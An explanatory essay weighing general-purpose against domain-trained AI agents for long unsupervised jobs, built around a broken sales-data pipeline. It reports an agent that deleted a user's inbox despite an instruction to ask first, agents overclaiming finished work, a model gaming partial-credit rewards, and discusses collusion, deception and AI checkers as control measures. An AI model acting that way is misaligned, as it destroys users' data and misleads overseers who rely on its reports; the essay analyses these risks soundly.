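# General-purpose versus domain-trained AI for long unsupervised work

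## The question and its terms

AI agents are systems that carry out a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some agents are built on general-purpose AI models, which also draft letters and explain tax rules. People disagree about whether these agents can do long jobs alone or whether such jobs should go to models trained for one field.

Suppose a chain of shops runs a data pipeline, a set of programs that copies each day's sales into a central database overnight and calculates totals for the finance staff. On Monday the totals are wrong. A competent engineer would need about two days to fix this because the first fault hides others. A supplier has changed its date format, the program that should have rejected the odd dates has been silently dropping rows, and three weeks of stored totals need recalculating without erasing the corrections that finance made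 by hand. Nobody has written a repair script for this combination of faults, so the options for unsupervised repair are a general-purpose model with the engineer's passwords, a model trained specially for data engineering, or either model inside software that lets it access only a copy of the database and tests every change before it goes live.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and used for many kinds of tasks without retraining. A domain-trained model is one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were trained, or trained further, for one field or task. Neither can repair a pipeline by itself, because a language model only takes in and produces text.

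An agent is a model that works towards a goal by using tools in repeated steps. The word has no agreed definition, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges before adopting one close to this one. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, a newsletter issue on the state of agents, distinguishes agents, which draw up their own plans, from ordinary automation, which carries out a plan somebody wrote beforehand. For example, automation can run the nightly pipeline, but finding out why it broke is work for an agent or an engineer.

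The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, checks and limits. It assembles a prompt from the instructions and the results so far, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The harness also enforces permissions, so it won't carry out a request to delete a table if the rules forbid it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, reports that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete, and that the same model gets measurably further in a better harness. The survey lists as an open problem how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the harness. A test score reported for a model therefore nearly always measures the model and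 its harness together.

Many harnesses include a verifier, which is a test, program, model or person that decides whether work is correct. For the pipeline, a good verifier would be a program that compares the new totals with the till records. Complaints from finance would also reveal errors, but more slowly.

### "Unsupervised" and "reliable"

Unsupervised work is work in which no person reviews the steps before they take effect. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people move towards it by first letting an agent run commands without approval while still watching the screen. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had switched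 from approving actions to watching the agent, which nobody does when it runs overnight.

The same study looked at nearly a million individual actions, from late 2025 and early 2026, by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see reviews that happened later. So most records of agent actions from that period describe work with a person involved, and they are weaker evidence about the pipeline left alone overnight.

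Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated runs and varied conditions, as distinct from whether it can succeed once. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their account of it from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and split it into four:

- consistency: the same task, run again, gives the same result;
- robustness: a renamed column or a dropped connection does not sink the job;
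- predictability: the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right;
- safety: failures, when they come, do limited damage.

An average score is not enough because two agents with the same average can differ in how consistently they succeed on each task. To calculate the measure of consistent outcomes, an evaluator runs each task several times, finds the share of successes *p* for each task, and averages (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of all attempts. The first always repairs the same half of the faults and never the rest, so *p* is always 1 or 0 and its score is 1. The second has an even chance on every fault, so *p* is about one half and its score is close to 0. A manager could leave the first agent to work without supervision on the faults it can repair. The repeat success rate, written pass^*k*, is the chance that all of *k* attempts at the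 same task succeed, and it also separates the two agents. For three attempts, averaged over the tasks, it is 50% for the first agent and 12.5% for the second.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. A later survey, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), adds recoverability (roughly, whether people can undo the damage) and governability (roughly, whether people stay in control) for systems that act on the world or retain memory.

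Rabanser and colleagues treat all four properties as independent of raw capability, which is what matters most for the choice between models. A weaker system can be highly reliable within its limits, while a stronger one can be erratic. In engineering, a system's operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which it is approved to work. Overclaiming, in which an agent reports work as finished or correct when it is not, does particular harm when nobody is supervising. For example, the engineer comes in on Wednesday and reads that the pipeline is fixed when it isn't, and finance sends out the wrong figures.

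### Three meanings of "long"

The two days in the example are human time, which is also the unit used by the best-known measure of agents, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it should finish at a stated success rate, according to a curve fitted to its test results. The time horizon measures difficulty, and METR, the research organisation that popularised it, states on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not mean how long agents can act alone. A task's length also depends on who is timed. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, so a task that takes a contractor two days might take the person who built the pipeline an afternoon.

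Running time is how long the agent itself works, and it is usually much shorter than the time a person would need. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. In early 2026, the median Claude Code turn, measured from when the agent starts to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes. At the time, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. That estimate doesn't conflict with the 42 minutes, because a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent runs.

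Running time can also overstate the length of an agent's tasks. The "always-on" agents of 2026 have no end date, but Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that they are idle most of the time. Such an agent wakes when a message arrives or a timer goes off, works for a while, saves notes and stops, so it may be in service for a month without doing a long task.

Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it. METR uses nearly the same name for a different quantity. Arguments about accumulating error depend on the number of steps and on how much each step relies on earlier ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. The pipeline is a long task in the relevant sense because each repair exposes a new fault that makes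 sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

Chen and colleagues also warn against confusing any of this with a long context, which lets a model take in a lot of text at once, or with long-term memory, which keeps information from one session to the next. A model can read the pipeline's entire code at once and still lose track of the job.

### How narrow is narrow?

"Specialised AI" covers several kinds of model. The narrowest is a model trained from scratch on one field, such as chess. Fine-tuning continues the training of a general-purpose model on examples from one field, such as a few thousand past pipeline repairs, and the model keeps much of its broad knowledge. Reinforcement learning in one environment uses practice rather than examples. The model attempts repairs in a simulated company, a verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour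 more likely, so the result can be only as good as the verifier.

A narrow deployment is any model, general or domain-trained, that its operators allow to do only certain things. Restricting a model in this way doesn't change its weights. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), a report for *Fortune*, includes an example from Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer. His security agents work under tight limits to gather evidence on each alert, filter out false alarms and judge whether the alert needs escalating.

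The distinction between general and domain-trained models is less clear than the terms suggest, because developers now routinely train general models to plan and use tools. Domain-trained systems also vary widely, from a general model fine-tuned for perhaps a few extra weeks to a chess program trained from scratch, which has almost nothing in common with a general model.

Narrowness of the model and narrowness of the job are separate choices, which gives four combinations:

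| | Narrow job | Broad job |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose model** | May only rerun failed loads and report the result | Has the engineer's full access and the instruction to get the totals right |
| **Domain-trained model** | Finds and converts malformed dates | Has the same full access and instruction, including any emails to the supplier |

Much of the public argument compares opposite corners of this grid, a general model with a broad job and a specialised model with a narrow one. Enthusiasts for the general model describe cases like that of the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, quoted by Goldman, whose agent reportedly did eight hours of work while he slept, drafting three project plans and booking his travel. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues for specialisation and cites chess, where programs far outplay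 the best human. Because both the model and the job differ between these cases, a difference in results can't be attributed to either one. Finding out what domain training adds requires comparing the two models on the same job, and finding out what restricting the job adds requires testing the same model on both jobs.

Evidence from a single cell can also support both sides. In December 2025 researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, IBM and elsewhere published a study of agents in commercial use, based on a survey of 306 practitioners. According to The Decoder's summary, simple, heavily constrained systems dominated, and they were built on leading general models and kept under close human oversight. The study can be counted in favour of general-purpose models because the agents ran on them, or in favour of narrow systems because the agents' jobs were so constrained.

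### An old dispute

In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve any formally stated problem by finding steps that reduced the difference between the present state and the goal. It could handle puzzles and proofs but not real-world problems. Around 1970 Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, who worked on DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, contrasted general and specialised programs in *On Generality and Problem Solving*. "The experts usually are specialists," they wrote. They estimated that on one family of compounds DENDRAL's specialised rules ran up to thirty thousand times faster than its most general methods. They also acknowledged that across most of chemistry the program performed as a novice "or worse".

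Expert systems, which encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, spread through industry in the 1980s and made the drawback of narrow expertise familiar. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, complained that such systems were brittle on problems their builders had not foreseen, and quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's remark that they usually fail to detect their own limits. People facing an unforeseen problem fall back on more general knowledge, so Lenat's team set out to give a machine a very large stock of it.

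Language models renewed interest in the question. In spring 2023, hobbyists ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in loops where it wrote its own to-do lists. Auto-GPT, the best known of these projects, drew enormous attention but tended to repeat steps without making progress. Promoters then billed 2025 as the year of agents, and by that December commentators were calling it a flop. The Decoder disagreed, arguing that the change had happened within ordinary models, which now planned and used tools without most users noticing.

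OpenClaw, a free assistant that runs permanently on the user's own machine and checks its task list at regular intervals, appeared in early 2026. By March, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs*, it had become the most-starred software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. In February Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described how her OpenClaw agent had deleted her whole inbox despite an instruction to ask first. The agent had worked well for weeks in a test inbox. Her story and Diamandis's are both anecdotes, but they come from the same cell of the grid, so the model's breadth cannot explain why his ended well and hers badly. By November Anthropic was reporting a resurgence of always-on agents, which it attributed to newer models with better judgement and lower costs.

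In the parallel debate over principle, Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that a system with finite resources does better by concentrating them on fewer tasks. They report that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Both claims could be true, and the engineer would still not know which system to leave in charge of the pipeline.

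There are three main positions on that practical question. Some would give the job to a general-purpose model, because two days of repairs are bound to include a problem that no specialist training covered. Others would give it to a domain-trained model, because they expect dependable work to come from training on the specific job and see breadth as a drawback. A third group thinks the choice of model matters less than the harness, the verifiers and the operating domain, and would first ask what the agent can break.

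## The case for general-purpose models

People who would give the broken pipeline to a general-purpose model can rest their case on four premises:

1. Long jobs contain steps that nobody foresaw, so a model trained for one domain will sooner or later meet something outside its training.
2. Recovering from an error draws on broad knowledge, because the cause may lie in a different field from the symptom.
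3. Methods that use more computation have tended to overtake methods that people specialised by hand.
4. Practice on many kinds of long task also makes a model better at kinds it never practised.

If these four premises are true, the general model is, or soon will be, the better choice for a long job, and its lead should grow as developers spend more on computing. All four are empirical claims. Researchers have run experiments on transfer between tasks, and decades of history provide evidence about the role of computation, but the evidence for the first two premises is mostly examples.

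### Unforeseen steps and recovery

The pipeline repair starts as data engineering. By Tuesday, it also requires deciding, as an accounting matter, which of finance's manual corrections still apply once the missing rows return, and asking the supplier whether the new date format is permanent. Practice on past pipeline repairs would do little to prepare a specialised model for either task.

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's essay *2026* defines general intelligence as the ability to "figure things out" and illustrates it with an agent looking for someone to promote a startup's product to software engineers. Job titles don't reveal who is good at this, so the agent looks for popular conference speakers and checks which of them have a real following online. It rules out one who has just changed jobs, then drafts an email to another whose employer has been laying off marketing staff.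 The whole task takes 31 minutes. The example shows why breadth would help, but Sequoia doesn't report how often such searches succeed.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed give a more general reason to expect surprises. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they describe their "big world hypothesis": the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every agent has to work with severe approximations. But this applies to general-purpose models too. Sutton and Javed conclude that an agent must keep learning while it works, which language models don't do, because their weights stay fixed in use. (The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do.)

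It is less clear that fixed weights matter over two days. In another podcast interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel objected that a model working on a maths problem will drop one approach and start again with a better one. Sutton replied that the models make no real adjustment when something unexpected happens. The kind of adaptation Patel describes is probably enough for the pipeline, provided the harness saves the agent's notes.

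A bold version of the premise about recovery appears in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. According to the post, an agent that is general enough and good enough at recovering from errors could work on tasks of any length, because it would keep noticing and fixing its mistakes. Each doubling of task length would then be easier than the one before.

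A case in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that recovery can depend on familiarity instead. Two agents attempted a search task, one trained on search and the other on household chores in a simulated home. Both failed at first. The search-trained agent made its queries more specific and recovered, while the other repeated nearly the same search until it failed. The models were small and neither had broad training as an agent, so the case doesn't refute the premise, but it shows that an agent can learn to recover in one setting and fail to do so in another.

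Both premises are also weaker arguments against a specialist fine-tuned from a general model than against one trained from scratch, because the fine-tuned specialist keeps much of the general model's knowledge.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin". Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a field into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off until other researchers make a breakthrough by scaling up search or learning. In chess, a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech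 recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

"The Bitter Lesson," Sutton's essay that supporters of general-purpose models often cite, compares hand-built knowledge with search and learning. It doesn't compare broad models with narrow ones. One of its examples, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. A model that learns pipeline repair by trial and error in a simulated company also uses the kind of method Sutton recommends, even if it is trained on nothing else. His lesson favors general-purpose models only if computation improves performance more when developers use it for broad training, and the essay's examples don't show that.

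Sutton is also unsure whether language models follow the lesson. He told Patel that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to supersede them.

Sutton's argument is also less useful to anyone who needs the pipeline fixed this week. He grants that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term", so even if he is right, specialists could be the better choice today, and perhaps for years.

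### Practice on long tasks

Sequoia Capital credits two techniques with letting agents work for longer: reinforcement learning, which trains the model to stay on track, and harnesses that compensate for its weaknesses. Reinforcement learning is difficult to apply to long tasks because an untrained model almost never finishes them, so there is almost nothing to reinforce.

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, describe one way round this in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They used an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, and 363 office-type tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers, where a successful attempt typically needed 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. They fine-tuned the model on 3,000 high-scoring attempts by a stronger model, then began reinforcement learning with partial credit, so that meeting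 eight of ten criteria earned 0.8. Weak attempts also received a small reward for using tools and finishing normally. With four attempts per task, only 16.8% of tasks produced a complete success, but 82.7% earned some reward. An earlier version of the reward had given credit for stretches of an attempt, and the model learned to do well on those stretches instead of finishing the job.

Their harness also helped by moving very large tool outputs into files that the agent could search, and by condensing runs of failed tool calls so that they didn't fill the model's context. Other harnesses summarise the history or pass notes from one session to the next.

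The training tasks included no software engineering, yet the model improved on two software benchmarks, from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. It also gained 3.5 to 9.6 percentage points on three outside tests of tool use. Perhaps more interestingly, the share of SWE-Bench Pro runs in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, although testing was not part of the reward. This is the best evidence here that training on one kind of long task can carry over to another. However, it comes from a single training run, and some of the gain may reflect the small rewards for effort. The trained model still failed nearly three quarters of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

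Xi and colleagues found much weaker transfer. They used five environments, including a web shop, a search tool and a simulated household, and trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of about 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. In the other four environments, the average gain was a little over 3 points for both. Some training lowered scores in other environments. After the larger model trained in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the available actions at every step, its score in the web shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The researchers think it had come to depend on the list.

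These results support the worry about specialists, since agents trained in one environment improved little in others and sometimes got worse. But they also show how much an agent gains from practice in the environment where it will work. Training on a mixture of all five environments gave consistently strong results, which favours breadth, but the mixture included every environment in the test, so those results are little evidence of how an agent would perform in unforeseen ones.

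Training on shorter tasks seems to help models with longer ones to some extent. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports training models on workflows of at most 14 tool calls and testing them on workflows of up to 28. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters passed more of the checks on the longer tasks as training went on, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model got worse on them late in training. Even a 28-call workflow is much shorter than two days of repairs.

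### Who holds this view

AI companies have the most direct commercial interest in general-purpose models, because they sell them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's forecast of a system that can complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. Even this system might need clarification when no one is available to give it, such as overnight.

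Sequoia's essay extrapolates METR's trend to project that by 2028 agents will reliably complete work that takes an expert a day, and by 2037 work that takes a century. Most of the agents it lists as ones companies can already "hire" are products for a single field, such as law, medicine or recruiting, so the list is weak evidence for general models over specialised ones. Sequoia discloses its interest ("We are investors"), but a firm that invests in startups could do well whichever kind of model succeeds.

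Most forecasters who extrapolate trends don't sell AI models. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls METR's time horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, and reports that progress had exceeded the group's expectations. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such extrapolations don't match real work. He calculates that, at 80% success, they give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI reports from its internal work and 41 times Google's. The forecasters could be right about the direction of progress but far off about what an agent can do in a particular company this year.

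### Work that no program can check

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Developers have much less to train on when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, so progress on benchmarks may not carry over to the parts of a long job that require judgement.

METR's latest results fit this objection. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

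One reply is that good habits transfer even when training doesn't reward them, as extra tests of Mehta and colleagues' model suggest. But the outside benchmarks in those tests are also graded automatically, so they show transfer from one kind of checkable work to another. A Redwood Research writer is pessimistic about transfer to work that can't be checked this way, and thinks that judgement doesn't currently generalise well between domains and is improving substantially more slowly than general agentic ability.

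A better reply is that agents can make more of a job checkable. The same author set agents to work on two software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents wrote their own tests and kept improving the software against them, so a bad decision usually showed up as a failed test and rarely ruined the project. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. The author had also spent an hour or two writing guidance and sometimes had to tell them to keep going. An agent working on the pipeline could similarly check its totals against the till records, but it could not use those records to decide which of finance's corrections to keep.

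The objection also applies to domain-trained models that learn by reinforcement, because they need a verifier as much as general models do. It is a reason for caution about unsupervised work by either kind of model, and it favours domain-trained models only in fields where they have another source of good judgement, such as expert examples.

### From faster progress to trust

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, for example, has moved towards this view in response to results. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated roughly 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess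 to over 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She put more weight on the individual tasks and on demonstrations such as a C compiler that agents wrote from a precise specification. She also argued that very long projects are often collections of shorter ones. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide a project of any size among the rest. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people rely on a shared understanding of the whole project that written tickets don't capture.

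By November, her January forecast looked too low. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is still well short of 100 hours, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks by then.

Cotra's revision was about how fast agents are improving, but her own figures show that they are still far from reliable enough to leave unsupervised. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Redwood Research's forecast for the end of 2026 has the same gap. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, it predicted that agents would succeed half the time at work that would take a person years or even decades,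 but 90% of the time only at work closer to hours or days long. The pipeline repair is about that long, and parts of it are harder to check than those tasks.

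## The case for models trained for one domain

Supporters of narrower systems argue that most of an agent's work is repetitive, so small specialised models could do it more cheaply and predictably than a large general one. They also argue that a system without broad abilities or open-ended goals can do less harm when it goes wrong.

People who make the safety argument often worry because they accept that general agents are capable, or soon will be. METR's rising time horizons are evidence against the claim that general models can't do the work, but they don't weaken the safety argument and may strengthen it.

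### Small models for repetitive steps

An agent repairing the pipeline might call its model several hundred times, often for routine tasks such as checking a log to see whether the load failed, converting a date, or writing the command that reloads Tuesday's file. Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that such calls should go to models small enough to run on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, or weights. The argument is partly vendor opinion, since the paper gives an NVIDIA contact address and cites several NVIDIA models and products in its support, though a footnote says the views are the authors' own.

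"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" describes an agent as "a heavily instructed and externally choreographed gateway to a language model". Long prompts restrict a general-purpose model to narrow tasks, such as choosing among a few tools and filling in a table name. If the agent uses so little of what the model can do, a small model fine-tuned for those prompts should be enough.

The program that reads the model's reply also needs it in an exact format. A general model knows many ways to write a tool request and may occasionally pick the wrong one, which stops the program. A small model that has practised only one format should slip less often. (A harness can also reject a malformed request and ask again, so this point probably matters less than the others.)

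According to Belcak and colleagues, serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation as serving one with 7 billion. They cite a survey of small models and three web articles for this estimate, and did not measure it themselves.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates how many model calls small models could take over in three open-source agents. For each agent, the researchers listed what it uses its model for and considered which of those uses would suit a specialised small model. They estimated that small models could handle about 60% of calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with models playing the product manager, architect, engineer and tester; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates ordinary programs by reading screenshots and simulating a user's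 input. They report no trial in which they swapped the models and counted failures, so these figures are informed guesses.

Even if the guesses are right, the agent's total bill would fall by much less than a factor of 10 to 30. Suppose every call to the large model costs the same, and small models take over a share *s* of the calls at 1/*r* of the price. The new bill is then (1 − *s*) + *s*/*r* times the old one. Replacing 40% of calls at a tenth of the price cuts the bill to 64%, and replacing 70% at a thirtieth cuts it to about 32%. The real saving may well be smaller, because the remaining calls are the hard ones, which tend to be long.

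The calls that still need a large model matter more than the cost. Belcak and colleagues would keep one, at least at first, for MetaGPT's planning and debugging, Open Operator's multi-step reasoning and the unexpected errors that Cradle runs into. Those same tasks are largely what make the pipeline repair difficult.

Their method for creating the specialists has the same limit. A company logs its agent's calls, removes sensitive data, sorts the calls into groups of similar tasks and fine-tunes a small model for each group, often by training it to imitate the large model's answers. They suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. This would work for a nightly check that has run thousands of times, but not for a combination of faults that nobody has seen before, because there would be no logs of it to train on.

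A rarely used specialist can also cost more than a general model shared among thousands of customers. The shop chain would have to keep its repair model running, or at least maintain it, for the few nights a year when something breaks. Belcak and colleagues accept this objection and agree that the economics depend on the case.

A more recent version of the argument comes from Exstill, a company that hopes to sell a chip for running small models. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) present their firm's design in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*. They measured a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA B300, a general-purpose AI chip, and found that it used 391 to 1,120 times as much energy as the arithmetic alone requires. They estimate that their chip, running a model of similar quality for twelve users, would use 690 times less energy than the B300, but nobody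 has manufactured it yet. Most of that saving comes from the hardware, so a small model with broad training could benefit too. Even in Exstill's plan, a large general model still composes the main answer, while small models screen prompts, choose tool calls and answer specialised questions.

### Easier to test

Ease of testing is probably a better reason than cost to prefer a narrow system for unsupervised work. A date converter, for example, takes a short piece of text and returns either a date or a refusal, so a tester can run it on the supplier's past files and count the mistakes. If it makes no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen dates, a standard statistical rule puts its error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, as long as future dates resemble the past ones. Testing a system that does two-day repairs to the same standard would be impractical, because it would require 3,000 independent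 repairs.

Drexler (2019) argues similarly in *Reframing Superintelligence*, about AI systems in general, that developers can test a stable product with one purpose extensively before release and reuse the tested parts in other systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants this kind of evidence for any AI system that acts on its own: a probability of failure and "a reason to believe that number".

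However, testing is easier because the job is limited. A general model that is only allowed to convert dates is just as easy to test, so ease of testing is an argument for narrow deployment. It favours domain training only if the training also makes errors rarer or easier to predict.

### Less harm when something goes wrong

Summer Yue's agent was able to delete her inbox because it had permission to delete mail. An agent that could only label messages could at worst have mislabeled them. The writers who have developed the safety argument furthest are mainly concerned with very capable agents that deceive people or escape their control, but some of their remedies also apply to accidents like Yue's.

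Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for thinking of advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services" rather than as a single agent with its own goals. These services would be a large collection of systems that each perform some task, including developing new systems. Together they could do anything a general agent could.

Drexler's argument uses two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is that more or less any level of intelligence can serve more or less any goal. The other is that agents with very different long-term goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Drexler points out that a translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. Acquiring resources wouldn't help it finish, and training for efficiency discourages wasted effort. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, even a superhuman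 system can serve a small goal that ends when the task does.

Drexler thinks such a system can have broad knowledge. A good translator has to know something about chemistry, history and sport, but still only turns one text into another. By his standard, the pipeline repair could be a bounded task for a general model too, provided the job ends when the totals are right. But a bounded goal is not enough to protect the records, because the agent could still overwrite finance's corrections by mistake.

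In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They think the severe risks require all three, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Developers can restrict intelligence by training a model on limited data for one task, or by training it to imitate a general model within one field, which is called distillation. They can also restrict the model's actions to that field. Bengio and colleagues think such narrow agents might be safe to operate, though some risk would remain.

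The proposed "Scientist AI" keeps broad intelligence but has no lasting goals and carries nothing over from one question to the next. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. Another weights those theories by how well they fit the data and how simple they are, then uses them to estimate the probability that a given answer is true.

A Scientist AI could check the agent that repairs the pipeline, though it could not make the repair itself. Before the agent overwrote three weeks of totals, the harness would have the Scientist AI estimate the probability that the change would destroy finance's corrections, and would block the change if that probability exceeded the company's limit. Bengio and colleagues say the checking system must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which rules out using a small specialist to check a large general model to save money. They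 published Scientist AI as a research plan and suggested fine-tuning an existing frontier model as a first step.

They acknowledge that a user could turn the system back into an agent just by repeatedly asking it what an agent pursuing some goal would do next and having a program carry out the answers.

They also warn that narrow agents could collude with one another. Drexler is less worried. He argues that collusion becomes harder as systems become more numerous and varied, and harder still if they remember nothing between tasks. Both claims are about systems much more capable than those of 2019 or 2025, and neither work tests its claim.

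Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and to hold developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine all three. Systems that are narrow, passive or weak could be exempted. He prefers what he calls "Tool AI", which includes capable narrow systems and broad systems that only answer questions. He also allows for composite systems in which people can follow how the parts work together. He wrote that there was strong evidence that general agents would arrive within a few years, and he wanted to stop the most capable ones before they did.

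Much of this supports giving AI narrow jobs or harmless goals more than it supports training it for one domain. Drexler expects specialised systems to do most of the work because he thinks specialisation makes learning and performance more efficient, but a broadly trained model could satisfy his safety argument. A Scientist AI would need very broad knowledge. Someone persuaded by these writers might therefore give the pipeline to a general model with few permissions and a strictly limited job.

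### Planning and joining the parts

If several specialists share the repair, something still has to decide which of them acts and in what order. Belcak and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the first, code written in advance calls the models. This is automation in the sense used earlier, and it fails when faults occur in a combination the programmer did not expect. In the second, a large language model plans the work and calls smaller models as tools, which leaves a general model making the decisions where a mistake can do the most damage.

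Proponents of domain-trained models expect the planner to break the work into pieces so simple that a small model needs little understanding of the whole. In the pipeline, though, breaking up the work is a large part of the repair. A date specialist could convert every malformed date correctly and a loading specialist could reload every missing row correctly, each passing its own tests, and together they could still erase the manual corrections.

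Drexler replies that coordination can be a specialised service too. Companies already combine people with very different skills, and their project managers need to know only a little about each field. For AI, he suggests representing tasks and services as points in a mathematical space, so that a program can send each task to the nearest suitable service. If no suitable service is close enough, a development service could build one, which would take time, data and computing power.

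He also cites a Google translation model in which one component sends fragments of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, which developed their specialities during training. This is better evidence for division of labour inside one model than for joining separate products, because the experts and the component that chooses among them were trained together. Matching tasks to services also assumes that someone has correctly identified the task, and on Monday morning the engineer knows only that the totals are wrong.

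### Pressure to let tools act

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act. One reason is speed. If human approval takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the process's speed. As the AI improves, approval takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and removing it becomes more tempting. Branwen writes that in chess played by teams of humans and programs, people at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 their mistakes were increasingly deciding games.

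The other reason is that acting can make a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment or spend more computation on a difficult part of a problem. It can also choose not to act, which makes it equivalent to a tool. Branwen concludes from this that the best agent can always match or beat the best tool, assuming it has enough data to learn when not to act. The loss of Yue's inbox suggests that this is a large assumption for unsupervised work.

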